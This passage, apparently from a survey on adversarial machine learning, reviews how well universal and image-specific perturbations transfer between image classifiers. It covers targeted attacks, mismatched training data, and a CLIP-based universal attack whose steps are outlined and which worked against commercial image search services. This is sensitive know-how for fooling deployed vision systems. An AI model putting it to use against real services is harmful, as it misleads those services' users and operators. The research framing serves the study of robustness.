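An attacker who doesn't know the target network can still choose the source network, and this choice can greatly affect how well the attack transfers. Shafahi and colleagues tested the transfer of 20-step PGD attacks between wide residual networks for CIFAR-10. A standard network kept 77.4% accuracy against perturbations from a PGD-trained source, but only 22.0% against those from a source trained against universal attacks. They conclude that attackers can make their attacks transfer better by first making their own network resistant to universal perturbations.

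Neither universal nor image-specific attacks transfer well to adversarially trained networks. Weng and colleagues tested perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 1. With the cosine loss and a budget of 10, the fixed perturbation fooled the trained network on 12.8% of images and the generator fooled it on 13.8%. MI-FGSM from Inception v3, with a budget of 16, succeeded on only 8% to 15% of images against three defended networks.

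### Aiming for a particular label

Making an unknown network give one chosen wrong label is much harder. Weng and colleagues tested eight target classes, using fixed perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with the margin loss. These moved 77.0% of images into the target class on ResNet-50, but only 11.8% on average on three other networks. The generator that makes a separate perturbation for each image reached 73.2% on ResNet-50 and 21.5% on the others. Using one perturbation for all images therefore didn't lower the success rate on the source network, but nearly halved it on unfamiliar ones. Perturbations of both kinds transferred from VGG-19 moved about 2% of images or fewer into the target class.

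Iterative image-specific attacks have the same difficulty. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on VGG-16 with cross-entropy loss (200 steps, ℓ∞ budget of 16) made other networks predict the chosen label for an average of 0.2% of images. The paper's own method, which attacks parts of the image as well as the whole, raised this to 10.2%.

### Targets trained on different data

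Most transfer experiments give the attacker a hidden advantage, because the source and target networks were trained on the same images and classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found this overlap in nearly all the studies they reviewed, including the one that introduced MI-FGSM. The overlap is also present in the COCO results, because the attacker computed v from other images but used a source network trained on ImageNet.

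Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and used some of them to train their own source networks. They trained generators of universal perturbations against those source networks that only had to separate one class from everything else, then tested the perturbations on ordinary ImageNet networks. Average accuracy fell by only 11% to 21%, depending on the generator. The sources differed from the targets in the number of classes as well as in the training data, so the difference in data may not explain all of the weakness. The comparison also includes no image-specific attack, and shared training data makes both kinds of attack look stronger than they are.

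Xu and colleagues show that a universal attack can do much better without the target's training data if its source model is general enough. They use CLIP, a public model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures to match images with text. Their attack adds v to public images, randomly changes their scale, rotation and position, and measures how CLIP's internal representation of each image shifts. It then updates v to bring this shift closer to the difference between CLIP's representations of the text for the target class and for the image's own class. The attacker needs to know the names of the target network's classes but never uses the network itself.

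The resulting perturbations produced the chosen label on up to 85.1% of ImageNet images and 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images, more than any of the transfer attacks that Xu and colleagues compared. They also worked on up to 84% of images in commercial image search services. These figures are the highest among the many networks and services tested, so they aren't comparable with the averages above. The advantage may come largely from CLIP, which an image-specific attacker could also use as a source model.
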